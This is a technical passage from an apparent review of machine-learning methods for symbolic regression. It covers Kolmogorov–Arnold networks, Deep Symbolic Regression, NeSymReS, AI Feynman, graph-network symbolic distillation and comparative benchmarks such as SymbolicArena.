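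$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{k=1}^{2n+1} H_k\big(h_{k,1}(x_1) + h_{k,2}(x_2) + \cdots + h_{k,n}(x_n)\big).$$

With two inputs, this takes ten inner functions $h_{k,i}$ and five outer functions $H_k$, arranged like a KAN with two layers.

The theorem guarantees that these functions exist and are continuous, but not that they are smooth. They can even be fractal, with detail at every scale, and a spline with a practical number of pieces cannot follow such a curve. Liu and colleagues recall that machine-learning researchers had for this reason dismissed the theorem as useless in practice. They expect the functions that occur in science to be better behaved, and they allow more layers than the theorem uses. For example,

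$$\exp\!\big(\sin(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \sin(x_3^2 + x_4^2)\big)$$

has a smooth representation with three layers but may have none with two. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Liu's first prototypes had two layers and none performed well on the scientific tasks he had in mind.

Liu and colleagues proved a second theorem, which covers only functions that have a smooth representation. For these, cubic splines with $G$ intervals can reach an error of at most $C/G^4$, so doubling the number of intervals divides this bound by 16. In one experiment, doubling the number divided the error by only about 8. Because the exponent doesn't depend on the number of inputs, Liu and colleagues claim to beat the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth that makes a table with ten points per input need ten billion entries for ten inputs. However,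 $C$ depends on the function and its representation, and neither theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find a smooth representation where one exists. In a review quoted in the forum thread *kan kolmogorov arnold networks*, Vikas Dhiman objects that the paper hardly uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem and that a KAN is an ordinary network with splines as activation functions.

### From curves to a formula

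Liu and colleagues show how to extract a formula from a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, using data from $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$. They start with five hidden nodes, although one is enough.

The first step is training with a sparsity penalty. A KAN has no single weight per connection, so the penalty uses the average absolute output of each curve, $|\phi|_1$. It adds up these magnitudes and also adds their entropy,

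$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is connection $i$'s share of the total magnitude in its layer. Two connections with magnitudes 0.5 and 0.5 have the same sum as two with magnitudes 1 and 0, but their entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. The entropy term therefore favours putting everything on one connection. Without it, the trained networks contained many duplicate curves.

Pruning then removes every node whose strongest incoming or outgoing curve has a magnitude of 0.01 or less. In the example, this leaves one hidden node and three curves, which look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. Next, the user picks a named function $g$ for each curve, or lets the software suggest one, and the software fits four constants so that

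$$\phi(x) \approx c\,g(ax + b) + d.$$

Finally, training continues but adjusts only these constants. If the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, the formula is almost certainly right. Here the software printed $1.0\,e^{1.0y^2 + 1.0\sin(3.14x)}$.

This does not always work. Liu and colleagues report that an unlucky random seed can leave a larger network than necessary even on this example, and that splines with too few intervals lead the network to combine several curves where one would be enough.

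### Multiplying without a multiplication unit

A KAN has no unit that multiplies, so it has to build the product $xy$ from curves and sums. Liu and colleagues trained one with five hidden nodes on this task, and pruning left two. All the remaining curves were straight lines or parabolas. For $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, the network computes:

| Node | What it adds up | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden node | $x$ and $y$ | 5 |
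| Second hidden node | $x^2$ and $y^2$ | 13 |
| Output | half the square of the first, minus half the second | 12.5 − 6.5 = 6 |

The resulting formula is

$$xy = \frac{(x + y)^2 - x^2 - y^2}{2}.$$

The network's formula for $xy$, $0.5(x+y)^2 - 0.5x^2 - 0.5y^2$, is correct for all inputs, but it contains three squares where a reader would expect a product. Expanding the bracket recovers $xy$, as long as the constants are exact. If the fit gave 0.51 instead of 0.5 for the first square, the expansion would be $1.02xy + 0.01x^2 + 0.01y^2$, and the reader would have to decide whether the small terms belong to the law. A network of the same shape could also have used $((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2)/4$. For positive numbers, one hidden node is enough, because $xy = \exp(\log x + \log y)$. A later version, MultKAN, adds nodes that multiply.

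An unfamiliar formula can also be informative. In special relativity, the velocities $u$ and $v$, measured relative to the speed of light, combine to $(u+v)/(1+uv)$. Liu and colleagues needed five layers to write this as a KAN by hand, but pruning found a network with two. They noticed afterwards that two layers suffice if one uses rapidity, a quantity that simply adds:

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv} = \tanh(\operatorname{artanh} u + \operatorname{artanh} v).$$

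The relativistic velocity-addition formula can be written using rapidities as $\frac{u+v}{1+uv} = \tanh(\operatorname{artanh} u + \operatorname{artanh} v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are fractions of the speed of light. For $u = v = 0.5$, both sides equal 0.8. "KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" suggests that a KAN could lead someone to the concept of rapidity. However, the pruned network had two hidden nodes and the rapidity formula needs only one, so the network may have computed something else.

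### Special functions, knots and electrons

Liu and colleagues tested KANs on 15 special functions of two variables, such as Bessel functions and elliptic integrals, which are common in physics but can't be written in terms of elementary functions. The best KAN had a lower error than the best ordinary network on all 15. For one Bessel function, the KAN's error was 0.000015 and the ordinary network's was 0.000345. In these cases the KAN produces a small set of curves rather than a formula. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a symbolic regression program cannot find a Bessel function that is missing from its operator set, while a spline can still approximate it. On 27 physics formulas from Richard Feynman's textbooks, KANs and ordinary networks did about equally well on average.

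The knot experiment shows how much a person contributes to finding a formula with a neural network. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same when the knot is deformed. Researchers at Google DeepMind had trained a network to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others, and mathematicians found a formula by studying the network's behaviour. That network had about 300,000 parameters and was right 78 per cent of the time. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues note that a group at Georgia Tech soon afterwards reached 80 per cent with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters, so KANs are not the only networks that can do this task with few parameters.

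To get a formula, they kept the three inputs that looked most important: the longitudinal translation $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$. They then tried several approaches:

| Source of the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians: $\lambda\mu_r/(\mu_r^2 + \mu_i^2)$ | 83.1% |
| KAN without hidden nodes | 62.6% |
| KAN with two hidden nodes | 84.0% |
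| The same KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| Separate KANs for numerator and denominator | 77.8% |

The most accurate formula is unreadable, with sines, tangents and exponentials nested inside one another. With top and bottom divided by 4.76, the refitted one is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{1.27\mu_r^2 + 0.74\mu_i^2 + 0.65\mu_i},$$

which resembles the mathematicians' formula, but only because Liu and colleagues had assumed that the answer was a ratio. The last approach gave a formula without $\mu_i$. DeepMind's team had found $\mu_i$ to be the most important input, whereas the KAN relied mostly on $\mu_r$. In another experiment, 200 KANs searched for relations among all 18 invariants without being told which one to predict. They found three, all of which mathematicians already knew.

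A third application concerned electrons in models of disordered materials, where some electrons spread through the material and others stay trapped. In one model, theory gives the boundary between the two as $\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2 = 0$, where $E$ is the energy and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ describe the material. The user looks at the trained curves, judges that nearly all are straight lines or parabolas, and restricts the software to these. Divided by the coefficient of $\alpha E$, the formula it returned is

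$$\alpha E + 2.14\lambda - 2.59 + 0.07E^2 + 0.03E + 0.17\alpha^2 + 0.04\alpha = 0.$$

It classified 99.0 per cent of cases correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropping the small terms and rounding the rest gets close to the true answer, but −2.59 rounds to −3 rather than −2.

They argue that this kind of collaboration is an advantage over symbolic regression, which they say either succeeds or fails and gives the user no intermediate results to work with. That is unfair to Eureqa and PySR, which return a list of formulas to choose from, and the paper doesn't compare KANs with either tool experimentally.

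### Comparisons with ordinary networks

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) derives formulas for the number of parameters and arithmetic operations in each kind of network. By these formulas, a connection whose curve is a cubic spline on five intervals has 11 parameters and takes 262 operations, while an ordinary connection with a single weight has one parameter and takes two operations. The paper therefore compares the two kinds of network at equal numbers of parameters and, separately, at equal amounts of arithmetic.

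On eight of the special functions, KANs did better than ordinary networks in seven comparisons when both had the same number of parameters. When both used the same amount of arithmetic, KANs did better in two and worse in one, and the rest were about level. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. Liu and colleagues had also reported that KANs retain earlier learning when trained on a new task, based on a test in which the five peaks of a curve were learned one after another. Yu and colleagues trained networks on three groups of handwritten digits in turn. KANs of every size tested ended with zero accuracy on the first two groups, while the ordinary networks still recognised at least half of the digits in each.

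Yu and colleagues then gave ordinary networks spline activation functions, and these networks matched or beat KANs on all eight special functions. The accuracy seems to come from learning the curves, wherever they are in the network. Their position may matter more for interpretability. Liu and colleagues had tried a similar hybrid, with learned curves on the nodes and ordinary weights on the connections, and found it much harder to interpret because the weights left too much freedom.

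Liu and colleagues already concede some of the critics' points in their paper. KANs usually train about ten times more slowly than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. The team regards this as an engineering problem and recommends KANs mainly for small scientific problems where speed is not a major concern. They also admit that tests whose true answer is a formula may be unfair to ordinary networks. In the conference version, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) still call for research into faster training.

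Comparisons from 2026 remain mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found KANs more accurate on 9 of 12 classification datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), ordinary networks were slightly but consistently better, though the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On its physics problem, where lower energy is better, a KAN reached an energy 0.0009 below that of an ordinary network with default settings. When the ordinary network had a different activation function and a tuned learning rate, the gap was below 0.0001, and which network did better depended on whether both were trained for the same number of passes through the data or for the same amount of time. Some published advantages of KANs may therefore come from comparisons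 with poorly tuned networks.

### Choosing the names automatically

None of these comparisons tests the step that replaces each learned curve with a named function, which determines whether a KAN yields the right formula. The standard automatic method picks the best-fitting function for each curve separately. This is unreliable because the four adjustable constants let different functions fit the same curve almost equally well. For example, $200(1 - \cos 0.1x)$ differs from $x^2$ by less than 0.001 between −1 and 1, but at $x = 20$ it gives 283 instead of 400. A slightly different training run can change which function the method picks.

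Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, add that a good fit to one curve may still damage the whole network's output, and that later choices then have to compensate. Their greedy method tests each candidate inside the network:

1. Select the most important curve that has no name yet.
2. Replace it with one candidate function, briefly retrain the whole network, and measure the error on held-out data.
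3. Restore the network and repeat this for every other candidate.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest error and go on to the next curve.

With ten curves, 20 candidates and 100 training steps per trial, this takes 20,000 steps. A variant that needs less computation chooses among the candidates during training, by relaxing the choice to a continuous one and then discretising it, and can add a short greedy search among the best few. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) also moves the choice of symbols into training. This makes KANs more like Equation Learners, because the list of candidates limits what training can find in both.

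Sovrano and colleagues tested the methods' stability on formulas from the Feynman collection by changing one setting at a time, such as the random seed, the network's width or the strength of the penalty. The standard method often returned different formulas after small changes. The greedy method was usually the most stable, and in the best case it reduced the median test error by 99.8 per cent. Sovrano and colleagues had switched off the standard method's optional preference for simple functions, because it can favour a wrong function when two fit almost equally well, so the results don't show how the standard method performs with that preference on.

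Another idea is to find better candidate functions. *Structure-Induced Interpretability in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, a talk at String Data 2025, describes using language models and image-recognition networks to suggest functions suited to the scientific field.

Noisy data probably make both the curves and their names less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that splines can be too fine even with exact data. With 1,000 training points, the error on new data was lowest at about 50 intervals and rose beyond that, as the number of parameters approached the number of points. Noise makes this overfitting worse, and it can easily hide a difference as small as the one between the cosine and the parabola above. *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2024) cites a study whose title mentions the "reduced effectiveness" of KANs on noisy functions. Noise matters for the scientific uses Liu and colleagues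 have in mind, because laboratory measurements always contain it, whereas most of their tests used data computed from exact formulas.

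## Deep Symbolic Regression and other networks that write formulas as text

An Equation Learner or a Kolmogorov–Arnold network must itself be turned into the formula, so the result depends on pruning, rounding and naming. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) instead used a network to write formulas one symbol at a time and tested each formula on the data. These formulas need no rounding because they already consist of definite symbols.

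### Sampling a formula

The method treats a formula as a tree, as genetic programming does, and writes the tree as a list in which each operator comes before its arguments. For example, $\sin(cx)/\log(y)$, where $c$ is a constant, becomes ÷, sin, ×, $c$, $x$, log, $y$. The list needs no brackets because each operator takes a fixed number of arguments.

At each step, a recurrent network gives every symbol in the operator set a probability, and the computer draws one symbol at random according to these probabilities. It also counts the places in the tree that still need a symbol. The count starts at 1, and the formula is complete when it reaches 0:

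| Step | Parent | Left neighbour | Symbol drawn | Open places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | ÷ | 2 |
| 2 | ÷ | none | sin | 2 |
| 3 | sin | none | × | 3 |
| 4 | × | none | $c$ | 2 |
| 5 | × | $c$ | $x$ | 1 |
| 6 | ÷ | sin | log | 1 |
| 7 | log | none | $y$ | 0 |

The second and third columns are the network's input. The parent and the left neighbour are more useful for deciding what comes next than the previous symbol, which a text generator would normally receive. At step 6, for example, the previous symbol is $x$, which lies on the other side of the division.

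The method avoids formulas that are not worth testing by setting the probability of certain symbols to zero. In the experiments, a formula had to have between 4 and 30 symbols and could not contain a sine inside a cosine or the logarithm of an exponential.

A standard numerical optimiser then finds the best value of $c$, and the formula receives the reward

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \text{NRMSE}},$$

where NRMSE is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the outputs. A perfect formula has a reward of 1. A formula that always returns the average output has a reward of 0.5.

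### Learning from the best formulas only

The reward has no gradient, because the formula consists of discrete symbols. However, the probability of writing a particular formula does change smoothly with the weights. It is the product of the probabilities of its symbols,

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = \prod_i p(\tau_i \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{i-1};\, \theta),$$

where $\tau$ is the formula, $\tau_i$ its $i$-th symbol and $\theta$ the weights. Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward, uses this fact. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that formulas with high rewards become more likely.

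The usual aim is to maximise the average reward, but a user of symbolic regression needs only one good formula. Suppose one network always writes formulas with a reward of 0.7, while another writes a perfect formula 5 per cent of the time and otherwise gets 0.3. The second network has an average of only 0.335, yet it is the one that solves the problem. Petersen and colleagues therefore maximise the average over the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of the formulas:

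$$J_{\text{risk}}(\theta; \varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau) \,\big|\, R(\tau) \geq R_\varepsilon(\theta)\big].$$

Here $R_\varepsilon(\theta)$ is the reward that separates the best fraction from the rest. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{risk}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(\tau) - R_\varepsilon(\theta))\, \nabla_\theta \log p(\tau \mid \theta) \,\big|\, R(\tau) \geq R_\varepsilon(\theta)\big].$$

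This method is called a risk-seeking policy gradient because it accepts many bad formulas to get a few very good ones. In the experiments, the network wrote 1,000 formulas at a time and learned from the best 50. If the fiftieth has a reward of 0.80, a formula with 0.95 gets a weight of 0.15 in the gradient, one with 0.81 gets 0.01, and one with 0.79 is left out. A small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out helps keep the network from settling too early on one kind of formula.

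### The Nguyen problems

Petersen and colleagues tested the method on the Nguyen problems, twelve short formulas that researchers in genetic programming often use. Each problem had 20 noise-free data points, and each method had 100 runs. A run counted as a success only if a computer algebra system confirmed that its formula was exactly equivalent to the true one. The table gives the success rates for seven of the problems and the average over all twelve. The "average reward" column is for the same kind of network trained with the usual objective.

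| Formula | Deep Symbolic Regression | Average reward | Genetic programming | Eureqa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^6 + x^5 + x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + x$ | 100% | 1% | 100% | 70% |
| $\sin(x^2)\cos(x) - 1$ | 72% | 5% | 45% | 73% |
| $\log(x+1) + \log(x^2+1)$ | 35% | 3% | 0% | 85% |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 96% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$ | 100% | 99% | 76% | 64% |
| $x^y$ | 100% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| $x^4 - x^3 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - y$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
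| All twelve problems | 83.6% | 46.7% | 60.1% | 73.9% |

The risk-seeking objective matters. On $\sqrt{x}$, the usual objective ended with the higher average reward, but its best formulas stopped improving early in training.

The researchers tuned the settings of Deep Symbolic Regression and genetic programming on two of the twelve problems (the sum of logarithms and $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$). This tuning does not explain Deep Symbolic Regression's lead, because without those two problems it still averages 87 per cent, compared with 65 for genetic programming and 74 for Eureqa.

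The problems are still very easy compared with real data, with at most two variables and almost no unusual constants. On five further formulas with constants such as 3.39 and 0.75, Deep Symbolic Regression succeeded in every run, while Eureqa succeeded in 48 per cent. However, the researchers had first checked that the optimiser would find the right constants once the form was correct.

A correct formula can also look strange. The operator set contained neither a square root nor any numbers, but the network could still express $\sqrt{x}$ as

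$$\exp\!\left(\frac{x}{x+x}\log x\right),$$

where $x/(x+x)$ supplies the missing ½. Anyone can simplify this by hand, and computer algebra does it automatically.

### A network that has already seen millions of formulas

Deep Symbolic Regression trains a new network from scratch for each dataset. The network receives inputs from the tree and rewards, but not the data itself. In *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*, Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021) introduced NeSymReS, a transformer trained once on a huge number of artificial formulas so that it can suggest formulas for new data immediately.

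Training data for this task is easy to generate. A program creates a random formula, fills in random constants, chooses random inputs and calculates the outputs. The network receives the input-output pairs and must write the formula. Biggio and colleagues prepared 10 million formulas with up to three variables and three constants. They drew new constants each time, so the network trained on about 225 million different equations in three days on a single graphics card.

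The network does not predict the constants. For the data from

$$4.2\sin(0.3x_1) + x_2,$$

it must write $\diamond\sin(\diamond x_1) + x_2$, where each diamond marks an unknown constant. Biggio and colleagues call this the skeleton. Training compares the skeleton with the correct one symbol by symbol and never tests whether it fits the data.

That test comes later, when a user supplies new data. The network's encoder condenses the data points into a set of numbers, and its decoder writes skeletons from them. Beam search keeps the 32 most probable partial skeletons at each step. An optimiser then fits the constants of the finished skeletons, and the program returns the formula with the smallest error after adding a tiny penalty for length.

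NeSymReS was more accurate than genetic programming and Deep Symbolic Regression on most test sets and time limits. On 52 physics formulas, it reached genetic programming's best accuracy more than a thousand times faster. Its accuracy rose steadily as the number of training skeletons grew from 10,000 to 10 million.

"Accurate" is a weaker standard here than in the Nguyen table. A formula counted as accurate if at least 95 per cent of its predictions, on inputs from a wider range than the data, were within about 5 per cent of the true values. By this standard, $x$ would count as an accurate formula for $\sqrt{x^2+1}$ on inputs above 5, where the two differ by at most 2 per cent.

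The comparison with Deep Symbolic Regression is also not clear-cut. Biggio and colleagues attribute its low accuracy partly to the constants in the formulas, but Petersen and colleagues reported perfect results on their own five formulas with constants. On the original Nguyen problems, the two methods were about equally accurate after roughly 1,000 seconds.

Training in advance makes the network fast but restricts the formulas it can find. NeSymReS cannot handle more than three variables, and it cannot write $x^6$ or $x^y$ because its training formulas did not contain them. If its first skeletons fit the data badly, it can only draw more from the same probabilities, whereas Deep Symbolic Regression changes its probabilities after every batch.

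### Looking inside the writer

A user can read and test a formula from NeSymReS without knowing why the network chose it. To find which parts of the network are responsible for such choices, van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, looked for circuits, small sets of components that together produce one behaviour, such as writing "sin" at the right place. The components were the encoder's attention heads, which combine information from different positions, and its feedforward blocks, which process each position separately.

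Their main tool was activation patching. To switch a component off, they replaced its output with its average output over 1,000 other formulas. A search algorithm then looked for the smallest set of components that was enough to produce the symbol when everything else was off. They accepted a circuit only if it met three conditions:

- With only the circuit on, the network still writes the symbol almost as often as before.
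- With only the circuit off, it rarely does.
- Switching off any single component of the circuit makes the result noticeably worse.

One circuit for "sin" had 57 components. In the full network, "sin" was always among the three most probable symbols where it belonged. This was still true with only the circuit on, but never with the circuit off.

Van Breda and Acar found 28 circuits for eight operators, and 13 met all three conditions. Some of the failures came from the patching method. For example, addition is so common in the training formulas that the network tends to write a plus sign even when all components are off, so no circuit for addition could pass the second condition.

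The circuits contained between 40 and 78 per cent of the components, which is far too many for a short explanation. The researchers suggest that the network has to spread the computation widely because it has only about 20 symbols to express complicated formulas. A circuit is also only a list of components, showing where the network selects "sin" but not how it recognises a sine in the data. The study covered only formulas that the network had reconstructed correctly, so it cannot explain the mistakes. Without constants, the network got 61 per cent of formulas right.

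Van Breda and Acar also trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict the symbol from the activity of a single component. The probes worked almost as well on components outside the circuits, and the difference was statistically significant only for the logarithm. A component can therefore contain information that the network does not use for the task.

### Writing a program or predicting the answer

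The advantage of an explicit formula is that a computer can check it. *RobustFill* measured how much this helps for programs. It trained two nearly identical networks on the same artificial examples of text editing, one to write a program and the other to predict the edited text directly.

The test consisted of 205 tasks from real Excel spreadsheets. For each task, the networks received four examples and had to process six more inputs correctly. The two networks did about equally well when the program-writing network wrote only one program. When it could write 100 candidate programs and keep the most probable one that reproduced the four examples, it solved 81 per cent of the tasks, while the direct network solved 53 per cent. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from checking programs against the examples. The direct network did not benefit from producing more candidates, because there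 was no way to tell which of several answers for a new input was right.

Direct prediction has the advantage of more often being partly right. It got some but not all of the six answers right in 33 per cent of the tasks, compared with less than 10 per cent for programs, which tend to be right or wrong for a whole column. Measured by individual answers, the gap between the two methods was only 10 percentage points. A network that is often partly right may be good enough for suggesting the content of one cell at a time.

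A stronger version of the program-writing network considered up to 1,000 candidates and also ran unfinished programs, dropping those whose output already differed from the examples. It reached 92 per cent, equalling Excel's FlashFill, whose developers had worked with the same 205 tasks. When the examples contained typing errors, the neural networks lost about 2 percentage points per wrong character. One or two wrong characters made FlashFill almost useless, because it looks for programs that match the examples exactly, while the network accepts the closest match.

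Checking a program against examples does not prove that it is correct. In one task, which involved reformatting international telephone numbers, many different programs fitted the examples. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) notes that purely neural methods tolerate errors in the examples but do not guarantee correctness.

### How neural and genetic methods compare

For years, most papers on symbolic regression tested their methods on different problems and defined success differently. SRBench, released in 2021, was the first large shared benchmark. According to Aldeia, it compared 14 methods, including genetic programming and deep learning, on hundreds of datasets. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) counts 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without one. When no formula is known, a benchmark can only measure how well a method's formula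 predicts, not whether it is right. Each method could also report the complexity of its formulas by its own measure, so the complexity figures are not comparable.

In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) nearly doubled the number of methods and asked researchers to agree on common rules for tuning and computing time. General benchmarks may still be a poor guide to how methods perform in a particular science. Aldeia describes a test of 12 methods on 28 cosmology datasets in which most of the methods performed poorly.

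*SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It collected 664 problems with known formulas, selected a representative 50, and gave 15 methods three hours per run. The next table shows 11 of the methods, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Type | Accuracy within the training range | Accuracy outside it | Match with the true formula |
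|---|---|---|---|---|
| FePySR | neural network combined with search | 60 | 55 | 48 |
| PySR | genetic | 70 | 66 | 45 |
| DSO | network trained by rewards | 39 | 34 | 43 |
| iMCTS | tree search | 78 | 73 | 42 |
| uDSR | network trained by rewards | 65 | 56 | 41 |
| DrSR | language model | 42 | 33 | 40 |
| LLM-SR | language model | 43 | 33 | 36 |
| E2ESR | pretrained transformer | 57 | 42 | 30 |
| TPSR | pretrained transformer with planning | 28 | 21 | 30 |
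| gplearn | genetic | 31 | 25 | 28 |
| PyOperon | genetic | 39 | 31 | 25 |

DSO and uDSR are descendants of Deep Symbolic Regression. The accuracy scores are logarithmic, and about seven points correspond to a tenfold difference in squared error. In the last column, a formula equivalent to the true one scores 100, and any other formula can score up to 50 if its structure is similar. In theory, a method could score 48 without finding any of the true formulas, so FePySR's score of 48 isn't the percentage it found.

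Neither neural nor genetic methods are clearly better. PySR is near the top in every column, which agrees with Cranmer's own tests, but two other genetic programs are near the bottom. The differences among the neural methods are almost as large. DSO matches the true formulas about as well as PySR but predicts much less accurately. iMCTS predicts best but comes fourth in the last column. In one run on a Nguyen problem, a method reached almost zero error with a formula that was not equivalent to the true one.

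Zhang and colleagues used default or recommended settings, so careful tuning could change the ranking. They also relied on a language model, Claude Opus 5, to simplify the formulas and judge whether they were equivalent. The scores don't measure whether an expert in the field would find a formula useful.

The two methods that use language models ranked in the middle. One of them, LLM-SR, has a language model write candidate equations as short programs. Both ran on Llama, an open model weaker than the best language models of 2026, so their scores may underestimate the approach.

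### Memorised equations

A pretrained network may do well on a benchmark because its training set contained the answers. Biggio and colleagues checked their 52 physics formulas and found the skeletons of all of them among the 10 million in the training set. The constants and inputs changed every time, so the network had not seen the same data points, but it had been trained to write every one of these formulas. Biggio and colleagues therefore added 200 formulas that did not occur in training. NeSymReS also did well on these, though less so on the versions without constants. Short formulas that are new to the network become harder to find as the training set grows.

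The problem is worse with language models, because textbooks contain most of the formulas that researchers use as tests. If a table has columns named "distance from the Sun" and "orbital period", a language model can write down Kepler's third law without using the numbers. LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark with 240 tasks, is designed to make this kind of recall less useful. Zhang and colleagues include tasks from it, but also the Nguyen problems and other sets that have been public for years.

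PySR and the original Deep Symbolic Regression avoid the problem because they start each search without knowledge of earlier formulas. A remembered formula that fits new data can be as useful to a scientist as one found by search, but a language model's high score on known laws is weak evidence that it could find an unknown one.

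## Formulas and programs fitted to the parts of a trained network

NeSymReS handles at most three variables, and any search for a formula becomes much slower as the number of variables grows. Researchers can use a network trained on the same data to split a large problem into several small ones. They can also fit a separate formula or program to each part of the network to find out what that part does.

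### Testing for symmetry and separability

*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) uses the simple structure of many physics formulas. For example, a force often depends only on the difference between two positions, so it stays the same when both objects move by the same distance $a$. Testing for this requires comparing $f(x_1, x_2)$ with $f(x_1 + a, x_2 + a)$, but a table of measurements rarely contains both points. The program therefore trains an ordinary network on the table and compares the network's predictions at the two points. If they differ by less than seven times the network's usual error, the program replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the variable $x_2 - x_1$. It runs similar tests for sums, products and ratios.

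Another test checks whether a formula is a product of two parts with no variables in common. For two variables $x$ and $y$, it computes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{s}\left| f(x, y) - \frac{f(x, \bar{y})\, f(\bar{x}, y)}{f(\bar{x}, \bar{y})} \right|,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average values of the variables and $s$ is the typical size of the output. Suppose both averages are 3. For $f = xy^2$ at the point (2, 4), the fraction is $18 \times 48 / 27 = 32$, which equals $f(2, 4)$, so the difference is zero. For $f = x + y^2$, the fraction is $11 \times 19 / 12 = 17.4$, while $f(2, 4)$ is 18. If the difference is small enough across the whole table, the program solves the two parts separately.

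Newton's law of gravitation, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, shows how the tests work together. The data contained three coordinates for each object instead of the distance $r$, which made nine variables with the two masses and $G$. The program first used the physical units to reduce these to six ratios, such as $m_2/m_1$. It then used the network to find two symmetries, which left four variables, and to separate the mass ratio from the positions. It could then easily fit one polynomial to the mass part and another to the reciprocal of the position part.

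Udrescu and Tegmark's program found all 100 formulas in a collection from Feynman's physics textbooks, compared with 71 for Eureqa. On 20 harder formulas, it found 90 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for earlier software. The program used its neural network to find fewer than ten of the 100 formulas. It found the rest by analysing units, fitting polynomials and trying short formulas one after another. The gravitation example needed about a million data points and tolerated noise of only about one part in 100,000.

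Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, used the network's gradients to find more general ways of splitting a formula. They report that the new version typically tolerates orders of magnitude more noise. People still have to prepare the data, and *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) identifies the choice of coordinates as a particular difficulty.

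### Forces in a graph network

In AI Feynman, the network only helps with the search, and the final formula describes the data. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues instead fitted formulas to the parts of a trained network, an approach known as symbolic distillation. Their graph network, which represents objects as nodes and their interactions as connections, predicted the accelerations of particles in simulations.

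The network has two trainable parts. The message function $\phi^e$ takes the properties of two particles, such as position, mass and charge, and produces a message, which is a list of numbers. The network adds up all the messages a particle receives, and the node function $\phi^v$ turns the total into an acceleration:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}_i = \phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\; \sum_{j \neq i} \phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)\Big),$$

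where $\mathbf{v}_i$ contains the properties of particle $i$. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the forces on a particle add up and the total divided by the mass gives the acceleration. But training uses only the accelerations, so the network never receives the forces.

This structure makes the search for formulas much smaller. If there are a billion candidates for each function, a search for both at once must consider $10^{18}$ combinations, whereas two separate searches consider only two billion candidates in total. When Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the raw data for all the particles, it found only formulas that fitted poorly.

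The messages also have to be compact. With 100 numbers per message, the network can spread information about the force over all of them, so no single number has a simple formula. Cranmer and colleagues therefore applied a sparsity penalty to the messages. In a "bottleneck" version, they instead limited each message to two numbers for motion in a plane and three for motion in space. In another version, they added random noise to the messages and used a penalty that turns unneeded numbers into pure noise.

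### Why the messages are mixtures of forces

Even in a perfectly trained network, the messages need not equal the force itself. In two dimensions, they could be $F_x + F_y$ and $F_x - F_y$. The node function could recover $F_x$ as half their sum and $F_y$ as half their difference, so the predictions would be just as good.

Not every encoding works, because the network adds the messages before the node function receives them. Suppose the messages were squared forces. Forces of 1 and 7 add up to 8, and forces of 5 and 5 add up to 10. Their squares add up to 50 in both cases, so the node function could not distinguish the two pairs.

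Cranmer and colleagues turn this into a general argument. If the predictions are correct for any number of particles, and one ignores mass, then the node function must convert one message $\mathbf{e}_1$ into one force and the sum of two messages into the sum of their forces:

$$\phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{e}_2) = \phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{e}_1) + \phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{e}_2).$$

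The node function is therefore linear in the messages. If the messages have as many components as the force, the function is also invertible, so each message is a linear transformation of the true force. Training does not favor any particular transformation.

A spring in two dimensions shows what this looks like. With a resting length of 1, its force is proportional to $(\Delta x, \Delta y)(1 - 1/r)$, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences in position and $r$ is the distance. For the most variable message component, symbolic regression returned a formula equivalent to

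$$\left(0.60 - \frac{0.60}{r}\right)\Delta x + \left(1.36 - \frac{1.37}{r}\right)\Delta y - 0.0025.$$

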